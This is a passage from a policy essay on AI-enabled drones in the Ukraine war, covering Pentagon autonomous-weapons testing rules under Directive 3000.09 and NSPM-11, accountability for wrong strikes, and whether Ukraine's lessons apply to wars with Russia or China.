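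Later events have been more favorable to them. Reports of the Molniya in combat began in May 2024, four months after the article. Volunteers developed it in their garages, and it does roughly what the Ovod's makers had promised. The V2U apparently no longer carried a modem within a few months. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a U.S. Army War College publication, goes further than Bendett and Pinelis did, arguing that the choices constraints forced on Russia worked better in operations than those abundance allowed the West to make.

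The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt said in 2021 that its Grom aircraft would command a swarm of up to ten smaller drones, but Bondar found no evidence that any such system had reached the front. When the Lancet's manufacturer advertised a hit on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, Ukrainian specialists who looked at the footage thought a human had probably steered the Lancet to its target.

Bendett and Pinelis say that Ukraine also tries things in combat, so any lead Russia has is over countries that aren't fighting. American firms have sent their drones to Ukraine to be tried in combat too, which makes the contrast between Russia and those countries less clear. According to the article, testing an AI system in combat directly violates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. However, an American company can get much of the benefit by having Ukrainians fly its drones.

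Combat also tests some aspects of a drone's performance better than others. A crew quickly learns whether its drone got through the jamming, but it has much less reason to find out whether the van it destroyed belonged to a civilian. An army that doesn't count such mistakes won't fix them, even if it quickly improves everything else. Bondar writes that Russia keeps refining the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused.

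The belligerents have an advantage in data that Americans can't easily reproduce. By December 2024 Ukraine said it had collected about two million hours of drone video. Bendett told International Policy Digest that footage this varied probably improves a machine's chances of success and that simulation could extend it, though he deferred to AI developers on how. He added that Ukrainian operators complain that AI drones cope poorly with small, rapid changes on the battlefield, which human intuition often handles better. Testers could also use the footage to run new software against recorded missions before anyone armed it.

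### What the directive asks for

Directive 3000.09 is less restrictive than its reputation suggests. Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the original in November 2012. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide programs through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that the changes made the policy easier to use without adding major new limits.

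According to Bendett and Pinelis, sponsors of a new weapon face one review before development and another before fielding. They must convince a board that they have minimized both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended attack. That takes repeated testing, including live fire.

The article overstates its case when it says that autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons like Russia's would have to pass these reviews. The directive generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from the senior-level review. As their makers describe them, the Shturm and the Ovod would probably qualify for the exemption, and so would the Molniya. If Bondar is right about the V2U, it would not qualify. An American version of the most common battlefield AI would still need testing, but it generally wouldn't need the senior-level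 review.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons isn't clear-cut. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. A commander facing heavy jamming would have a strong reason to lift that restriction.

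This matters for the article's central choice, between untested AI and no AI. An army has options in between, such as fielding terminal guidance, which is narrow and fairly easy to test, while holding back software that selects its own targets. The Pentagon can also waive the directive's requirements, and Congress included a provision on notification of such waivers in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A waiver gets a weapon to the front sooner, but the soldiers using it still know no more about how it fails, which is the danger that Bendett and Pinelis had in mind. The choice they describe is a real dilemma for fully autonomous weapons, but much less of one for other weapons that use AI.

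### Three to five years

Bendett and Pinelis wrote that American caution assumes the country has three to five years to build its testing infrastructure and to test and redesign its AI. They criticized this assumption and thought it increasingly likely that the need would come sooner.

Counting from January 2024, the period ends between January 2027 and January 2029. The United States was fighting Iran before the earlier date. That war didn't force the choice they feared on a large scale, but it showed that Washington could not set the timetable.

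Their own remedy has the same weakness. Test ranges take years to build and staff take years to train, so money spent in 2024 would have done little for a war in 2025. They said the strategy "will need to be adjusted" if time ran short, but didn't say how. The sensible adjustment would be for the military to decide in advance which kinds of autonomy it would accept with partial testing and which it would refuse even in an emergency.

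### Testing since 2024

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying that some of its work was redundant. The order removed people whose job was to tell the Pentagon when a test wasn't good enough. It did not close any ranges, because the office mostly supervises tests that the services run.

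The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed a year later, signed by Donald Trump on 5 June. Much of it is about adopting AI faster, but it also names assurance as one of four pillars of policy. On paper, it addresses most of the gaps in infrastructure, methods and staff that Bendett and Pinelis found. It calls for an AI test range, gives the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standardized ways of testing AI, and tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers.

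The memorandum provides no money, so the test range depends on what Congress appropriates. The Pentagon is to submit its testing methods through the director of the National Security Agency, so those methods may focus more on whether an enemy can tamper with a system than on whether a drone can tell an army truck from a delivery van. But the memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside intended operating conditions. Ukrainian operators' complaints suggest that AI drones are weakest in such conditions. Performance there is also the hardest thing to test, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen.

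Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the policy every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the existing version lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Adding them would do more for Bendett and Pinelis's cause than merely speeding up approvals. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, feared an update that only sped up approvals. He asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon chief would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgment over the use of force.

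The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has been largely unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long reviews take or how many weapons fail them, and even a published text might not change that. A Senate committee approved its own, more detailed rules in the summer, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their path through Congress as uncertain. The House version defers more to the Pentagon.

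Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up a command to field drones. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the new command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems rapidly and to win "the cost exchange". The mission doesn't mention testing, which may only mean that testing is someone else's job. But the team building the command has a chief executive who reports directly to Hegseth, while NSPM-11 puts no single official in charge of AI assurance.

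### Could assurance become the delay?

Bendett wants soldiers to get new equipment quickly, and he and Pinelis want it thoroughly tested. These aims conflict. If a new drone's advantage lasts three months at most, the enemy will have learned to stop it before a six-month test is finished. And if testing has to start over after every software update, it will never end.

Bendett and Pinelis recognize this problem, and themselves complain about an acquisition system preoccupied with safety, but they don't resolve it. One possible solution is to test components rather than whole drones. The Pentagon could test a guidance module thoroughly, let many manufacturers use it, and repeat only the tests that a given change affects. A new battery or radio would need a quick check, while new software for choosing targets would need a long one. This would suit terminal guidance well, because the task is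 narrow and an operator has already approved the target. It would work less well for systems like the V2U, because retraining the network could change its behavior in ways that a partial retest might miss.

Assurance can become an excuse for delay, particularly if officials demand the same proof from a $300 drone with target lock as from one that finds and attacks targets on its own. But skipping it does military as well as moral harm. Soldiers tend not to use weapons they don't trust, and the Ukrainian operators who worry about AI drones don't object to drones in general.

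### Who answers for a wrong strike

Bendett told International Policy Digest that his main ethical worry is letting a system decide what counts as a target. Near the front in Ukraine, it isn't always clear who is a civilian, and a military AI could choose wrongly. He also worries that an enemy could hack or corrupt such a system, or even turn it on its own operators. Finally, he asks who is responsible when a machine decides on its own to strike and the decision is wrong.

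Testing can reduce the risk of misidentification but not eliminate it, because a person carrying a long object may be a soldier or a farmer, and more training footage won't always settle which. Hacking is easier to address. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Cutting the radio link, as the V2U's designers did, makes a drone harder to hijack in flight but also prevents anyone from calling it back.

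Responsibility is the hardest of the three. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That identifies who must answer for an attack, but not what they should have known beforehand. Suppose an American commander launches a drone like the V2U at a supply road and it attacks a market instead. If testers had recorded that the software mistakes parked cars for military vehicles, the commander ignored a known risk. If nobody had tested it, the commander could say, perhaps truthfully, that the attack was unforeseeable, and the blame would belong with whoever decided to field the drone untested.

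## Whether the lessons apply to a war with Russia or China

Bendett's advice on buying and testing drones assumes that an American war could look at least partly like the one in Ukraine. He told International Policy Digest that some people in the US military reject that assumption and expect a war with China to go differently. Their doubt is much more reasonable for a war with China than for one with Russia. Russia would probably fight NATO on land, close to where it is fighting now and with much the same army. China would fight across water, and its last major war was in 1979.

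### Distance, aircraft and missiles

Justin Bronk, who studies airpower at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, makes the best case that Ukraine is a poor guide to the Pacific. In *America's Drone Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2025, he argues that small drones matter so much in Ukraine because of conditions peculiar to that war. Neither side controls the air. Both armies lost many of their best armored units early on, and neither has managed large-scale maneuver since mid-2023. Artillery ammunition has become scarce. As a result, small groups of infantry probe through minefields along a front of more than 600 miles, and cheap quadcopters work very well against them.

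Bronk thinks drones get too much attention even in Ukraine. He attributes Ukraine's trouble holding key positions in 2024 and 2025 to glide bombs of 500 to 3,000 kilograms. Russian jets release hundreds of these a week from more than 40 miles behind the front, and the bombs kill dug-in troops far more effectively than small drones do.

American forces would fight a war over Taiwan mainly in the air and at sea. Bronk estimates that US fighters can operate only 350 to 600 miles from where they take off or refuel, so they would need tankers flying dangerously close to Chinese missiles and fighters. He says the longest-range fiber-optic drones in common use reach about 15 miles. Ukrainian manufacturers claim up to 30, but both ranges are tiny compared with the some 1,700 miles between Guam and Taiwan. Quadcopters also can't stop ballistic missiles or high-altitude jets.

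Bronk adds that China has the world's largest drone industry and still prioritizes crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. He expects China to have around 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It already has roughly 60 modern radar planes, while the US Air Force has 16 serviceable ones, all badly worn. He wants Washington to spend on long-range missiles, fighters, bombers and submarines.

China's spending on jets is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country that can switch civilian factories to military drones in wartime has good reason to spend in peacetime on jets, which it can't build at short notice. Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, expect that China would use drones against Taiwan "on a scale unseen in human history." But Bronk's argument about distance doesn't depend on what China buys.

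Matthew Mai had criticized Replicator on other grounds in December 2023, in The Diplomat's *Is the US Military Learning the Wrong Lessons About Drones?* He argued that new technology gives only a brief advantage. Ukraine was then losing about 10,000 drones a month to Russian jamming, according to RUSI. Soldiers on both sides were hiding from drones, and the Ukrainians were also setting out plastic decoys. China was watching, and had already given its ground air-defense units guns, jammers and shoulder-fired missiles to use against drones.

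Drones have become more lethal than Mai expected, because fiber-optic cables and terminal guidance have got around much of the jamming. But his main premise, that an advantage in drones doesn't last, has held up. Bendett shares it, and says an advantage lasts three months at most. Mai concludes that the Pentagon shouldn't expect cheap drones to offset China's numbers, which is compatible with Bendett's conclusion that it should learn to change its drones quickly.

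### "Adversaries get a vote"

In answer to the skeptics, Bendett told International Policy Digest that wars rarely unfold as expected, rather than forecasting how a Pacific war would go. The United States went into Afghanistan with an overwhelming advantage, and twenty years later the Taliban were still there. Opponents also choose how to fight, and they can all learn from Ukraine. American troops may therefore face drone warfare like Ukraine's whether or not they planned for it.

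Bendett has good evidence that the know-how is spreading. In May 2025 he told the Center for the National Interest that militaries, rebels and terrorist groups in the Middle East, Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America were flying drones much like those in Ukraine. YouTube has videos on how to assemble an FPV drone. Other instructions, in Russian and Ukrainian but easily translated, explain how to fly one or what to do in a drone attack. By late 2025 he had added criminal organizations to the list and said that such groups were arming themselves with fiber-optic drones.

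American forces have already faced drones on land and at sea. A counter-drone study by CNAS (2025) has chapters on the Army "under fire" between October 2023 and February 2024 and on the battle of the Red Sea, which ran until May 2025.

Afghanistan is a weaker example. It shows that starting with far superior forces doesn't guarantee victory, but the United States was fighting a patient insurgency there, which doesn't suggest that a naval war would settle into trenches. The unpredictability of war also weakens Bendett's argument, because it means nobody can foresee that the next war will resemble Ukraine. And although China would influence how a war is fought, that wouldn't change the distance between Guam and Taiwan.

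Operation Spiderweb would have been a better example for Bendett. In June 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian bomber bases and launched them. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometers from Ukraine, but the drones had only a short flight. Bronk's strategy relies on fighters, tankers and a handful of radar planes, all of which spend much of their time parked. Even if small drones can't win a Pacific war for the United States, an enemy might still use them to seriously damage US forces there.

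Bendett's argument supports buying insurance, but it doesn't establish how much to buy. Insurance against some of these dangers is cheap. A hundred thousand FPV drones at $10,000 each, ten times the top Ukrainian price, would cost $1 billion, about as much as three of the Air Force's planned F-47 fighters at the price Bronk gives. Bronk's warning about neglecting aircraft has little force at that scale. It has much more force against the $55 billion the administration has requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is about the price of 180 F-47s.

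It also doesn't show that small drones would decide a war in the Pacific, and Bendett doesn't say they would. He told the Center for the National Interest that the attritional fighting in Ukraine is "unique", although others can replicate many aspects of it and already do. He predicted that future conflicts will feature "some of what we're seeing in Ukraine", a modest claim that is very likely true.

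### Russia, an opponent that learns

The lessons apply most easily to a war with Russia, because the Russian army is one of the two armies they are drawn from. Curtis Buzzard, a retired general who led the American and NATO commands supporting Ukraine, made more than 30 trips there in two years. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Buzzard (2026) stresses that Russia is changing its tactics, training and force structure in response to the same fighting.

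Bendett described some of those changes to the CSIS audience in May 2025. Russia was planning its unmanned systems force and rewriting its training to include lessons from Ukraine. It was also practicing a layered defense against drones, in which signals specialists identify what is flying, jammers try to bring it down, and soldiers with shotguns and nets deal with the rest. But troops on many sections of the front lacked training, and on both sides, units shot down their own side's drones because they failed to warn each other.

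Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said on Telegram that Russia planned for the new force to have 165,000 personnel by the end of 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. This is an enemy's account of a plan, so the real number could be much lower. In 2025 Russia also opened its first drone school for children, where veterans of the war teach future pilots to assemble and fly drones.

Bendett said that Russians admit Ukraine's advantage in sea drones and started over, borrowing from Ukrainian designs. By May 2025 they had about half a dozen types in development, some of them steered over Starlink, as Ukraine's are.

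Frontline leaders cited in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* think Russian drone innovation is probably now slightly ahead of Ukraine's. They attribute this partly to Russia standardizing on a limited number of models, while Ukraine uses dozens if not hundreds. This complicates Bendett's advice to let many more small companies compete, since every extra model needs its own training and spare parts. The Pentagon could invite many firms to compete and then buy only a few designs in large numbers.

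Bronk thinks NATO shouldn't copy Ukraine in Europe either. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025), he argues that relying too heavily on drones is causing Ukraine's forces significant problems. He calls Russia's counter-drone capabilities "the most formidable" on earth, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. A NATO army that relied on drones would therefore attack Russia where its defenses are strongest and give up an advantage in airpower that Ukraine never had.

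That is a good argument against replacing artillery and aircraft with drones, but Bendett doesn't propose doing so. It doesn't weaken the case for preparing to face Russian drones, which Bronk wants NATO to do more of. Hoffmann (2026) warns in *NATO Must Prepare for Russian Missile Swarms* that it would be foolish to think Russia's much larger output of unmanned munitions threatens only Ukraine.

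Skeptics in the Army also argue that skilled American maneuver would prevent the kind of stalemate in which drones are most effective. Andreasen (2026), in *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, says he has often heard this from senior leaders. He cites the exercise at Hohenfels that spring in response. The American armored brigade had its standard jammers and counter-drone equipment, but the Ukrainians' drones found its moving vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised. Simulated strikes then eliminated the brigade, and the controllers had to keep returning vehicles to the scenario so the exercise could continue.

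Andreasen coordinated the Ukrainians' participation and hoped that an American defeat would push the Army to move faster, so he isn't a neutral witness. A ground exercise also can't show what NATO's air forces would do to the drone crews. Still, "we fight differently" is a prediction about American skill, and an armored brigade failed to bear it out when it lost to experienced drone crews in the exercise.

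Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that drone swarms can restore the offense if commanders have a clear concept for using them, and he explores how American forces might use them in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. If he is right, the defender's advantage that Bendett describes could be temporary. But Bendett said in late 2025 that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous swarms in Ukraine, so Jensen's proposal goes beyond what the war has shown.

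### China, observer and supplier

China is studying the war. In *Learning Without Bleeding*, Lee and Bondar (2026) traced how quickly Chinese analysts notice new tactics and how China's military, the People's Liberation Army, puts them to use. Lee and Bondar examined more than 90 Chinese sources, according to the Ukrainian site Militarnyi (2026). Chinese experts typically describe a new battlefield tactic within four months, but the tactic takes at least a year to enter doctrine and practice. By Bendett's estimate, a technical advantage in Ukraine could appear and disappear at least four times in that year.

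China can move faster when a danger seems pressing. Four and a half months after Operation Spiderweb, its forces held exercises to counter the same kind of infiltration. China may also be learning directly from Russia. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general whom CEPA quotes, says Russia has formed a "learning community" with China, Iran and North Korea.

According to Militarnyi, the study identifies China's main limits as its lack of combat experience and its rigid, centralized command. Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, likewise finds likely weaknesses in joint warfare and in mission command, the practice of letting junior leaders decide how to carry out an order. Those weaknesses would matter in a drone war because improvement in Ukraine depends on soldiers saying bluntly what has stopped working. The United States could do better than China in this area if it followed Bendett's advice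 to listen to its troops.

The Chinese military studies the war mainly as a potential target, and its analysts are most interested in Ukraine's sea drones and its strikes on air bases. Their interest suggests that these lessons apply to Taiwan, because an invasion would need ships to cross the strait and aircraft to cover them. Dickinson (2026), in *Ukraine is now a drone superpower*, reports that Ukrainian sea drones recently sank a Russian warship in the Mediterranean. In May 2025 Bondar put the range of such boats at 300 to 400 kilometers, and the Mediterranean is farther than that from any Ukrainian port, so either their range has increased or Ukraine launched them from somewhere closer.

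China is also supplying drones for the war it is studying. At CSIS, Gregory Allen mentioned that China had said it cut off both armies from DJI's drones, and Bendett replied, "No, not really." Russian soldiers were still raising money for Mavics, which anyone could buy in shops or online. He said a substitute built from domestic components could cost significantly more.

Russia depends on Chinese suppliers for much more than quadcopters. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026) reports that most Russian FPV drones now use fiber-optic cable, while heavier one-way attack drones mostly use mesh radio networks, which are harder to jam because they link many transmitters. Chinese companies sell Russia both the fiber and the modems for these networks. *Drone Saturation* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025) calls it essential to disrupt the flow of Chinese electronics to Russia, but Bendett's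 account suggests this would be hard. He told International Policy Digest that sanctioned goods reach Russia through Turkey, the Gulf states, Central Asia and elsewhere, and that some of these countries depend economically on the trade.

Ukraine and Russia can each use millions of drones because both buy parts from China. In a war between the United States and China, only China could count on that supply, which weakens the comparison with a Pacific war more than the skeptics usually say. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, treats China's civilian drone industry as a source of future military technology, and Singer and Van Oudenaren think its factories would be a huge advantage in a long war. Ukraine's output is therefore a poor guide to how many drones the United States could build in such a war, though it may give a fair idea of how many it would face.

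### Drones that could reach Taiwan

Even Bronk thinks small drones would help Taiwan, which could use hundreds of thousands or millions of them against troops landing on its beaches. But Ukraine has brought in parts by land throughout the war, and Taiwan is an island that China could blockade. Taiwan would need to have most of its drones, or the parts to build them, before the war began.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, drones would play a central role in the Air Force's defense of Taiwan, but they would need more range, more autonomy, better sensors and a better chance of surviving than the drones used in Ukraine.

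The United States has long-range drones, such as the Predator and the Global Hawk. But as Bendett told the CSIS audience, it built its lead in drones in the early 2000s, against enemies who could not shoot them down or jam them. Drones over Ukraine face countermeasures at every range and on every frequency. China would have at least as many countermeasures, so even drones with enough range to reach their targets might not survive the flight.

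Bronk thinks drones able to do both will be expensive. He expects stealthy uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters to cost $20 million to $30 million, and even one-way attack drones with enough range and performance to cost hundreds of thousands. He overestimates the cost of range alone. Some versions of the Geran fly more than 1,500 kilometers, and Bendett puts the price at $70,000 at most. A drone like that could reach the Taiwan Strait from Okinawa or the northern Philippines, if Japan or the Philippines allowed it. But a propeller drone would take hours to get there, and a ship could move in that time. A drone that could find and hit the ship despite Chinese jamming would cost more.

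More expensive drones would probably also change more slowly. In CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), Stacie Pettyjohn found that innovations based on commercial technology spread quickly to the enemy, but that Ukraine could not fully match Russian drones that used specialized military technology. Bendett's three-month limit may therefore not hold in the Pacific, where the side that starts with better long-range drones could keep its lead for years.

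The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, which follows Replicator up to December 2024, considers fully autonomous weapons necessary to defend the island because jamming would cut drones off from their pilots. It judged that weapons with enough range and autonomy were at least five years away. Russia's probable use of the V2U in 2025 doesn't refute that, because the drone has far too short a range. The Belfer Center also thinks China's most likely move is a blockade, and that American leaders would then be wary of letting a machine start a war by mistake and would probably limit autonomous systems to jobs such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines.

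### Would more drones start an arms race?

The Belfer Center supports Replicator but warns that it will worsen the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look threatening to the other. China could answer American drones with more drones and counter-drone weapons, and the rising tension could set off the war that Washington wants to prevent. An arms race might also favor China, which has more industrial capacity, lower costs and a stronger commercial drone industry.

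Replicator has probably done little to start such a race. It had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline, and China was already preparing for drone warfare because of what it saw in Ukraine. The warning about industry is more serious, because the United States would be competing where China is strongest if it tried to match China drone for drone. Bendett's advice to buy in quantity needs that qualification, which he doesn't give in his 2025 interviews.

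Some preparations are also less threatening than others. Taiwan's FPV drones could not cross the strait, which is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so they would be dangerous only to an invader. Long-range swarms that could strike Chinese bases would be more threatening, because Beijing couldn't tell whether they were meant for defense or a first strike.

Hiding and protecting forces is even less provocative. In At the Water's Edge's *What is the war in Ukraine teaching the world about modern warfare?*, Bendett and the host, Scott Kelly, discuss a lesson for the US military, that small drones have made forces near the front so visible that militaries must rethink how they move, hide and survive. Aircraft on Pacific airfields face the same problem, because satellites can already see them. The Air Force could spread them over more bases, build shelters and guard the surrounding area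 against raids like the one that hit Russia's bombers.
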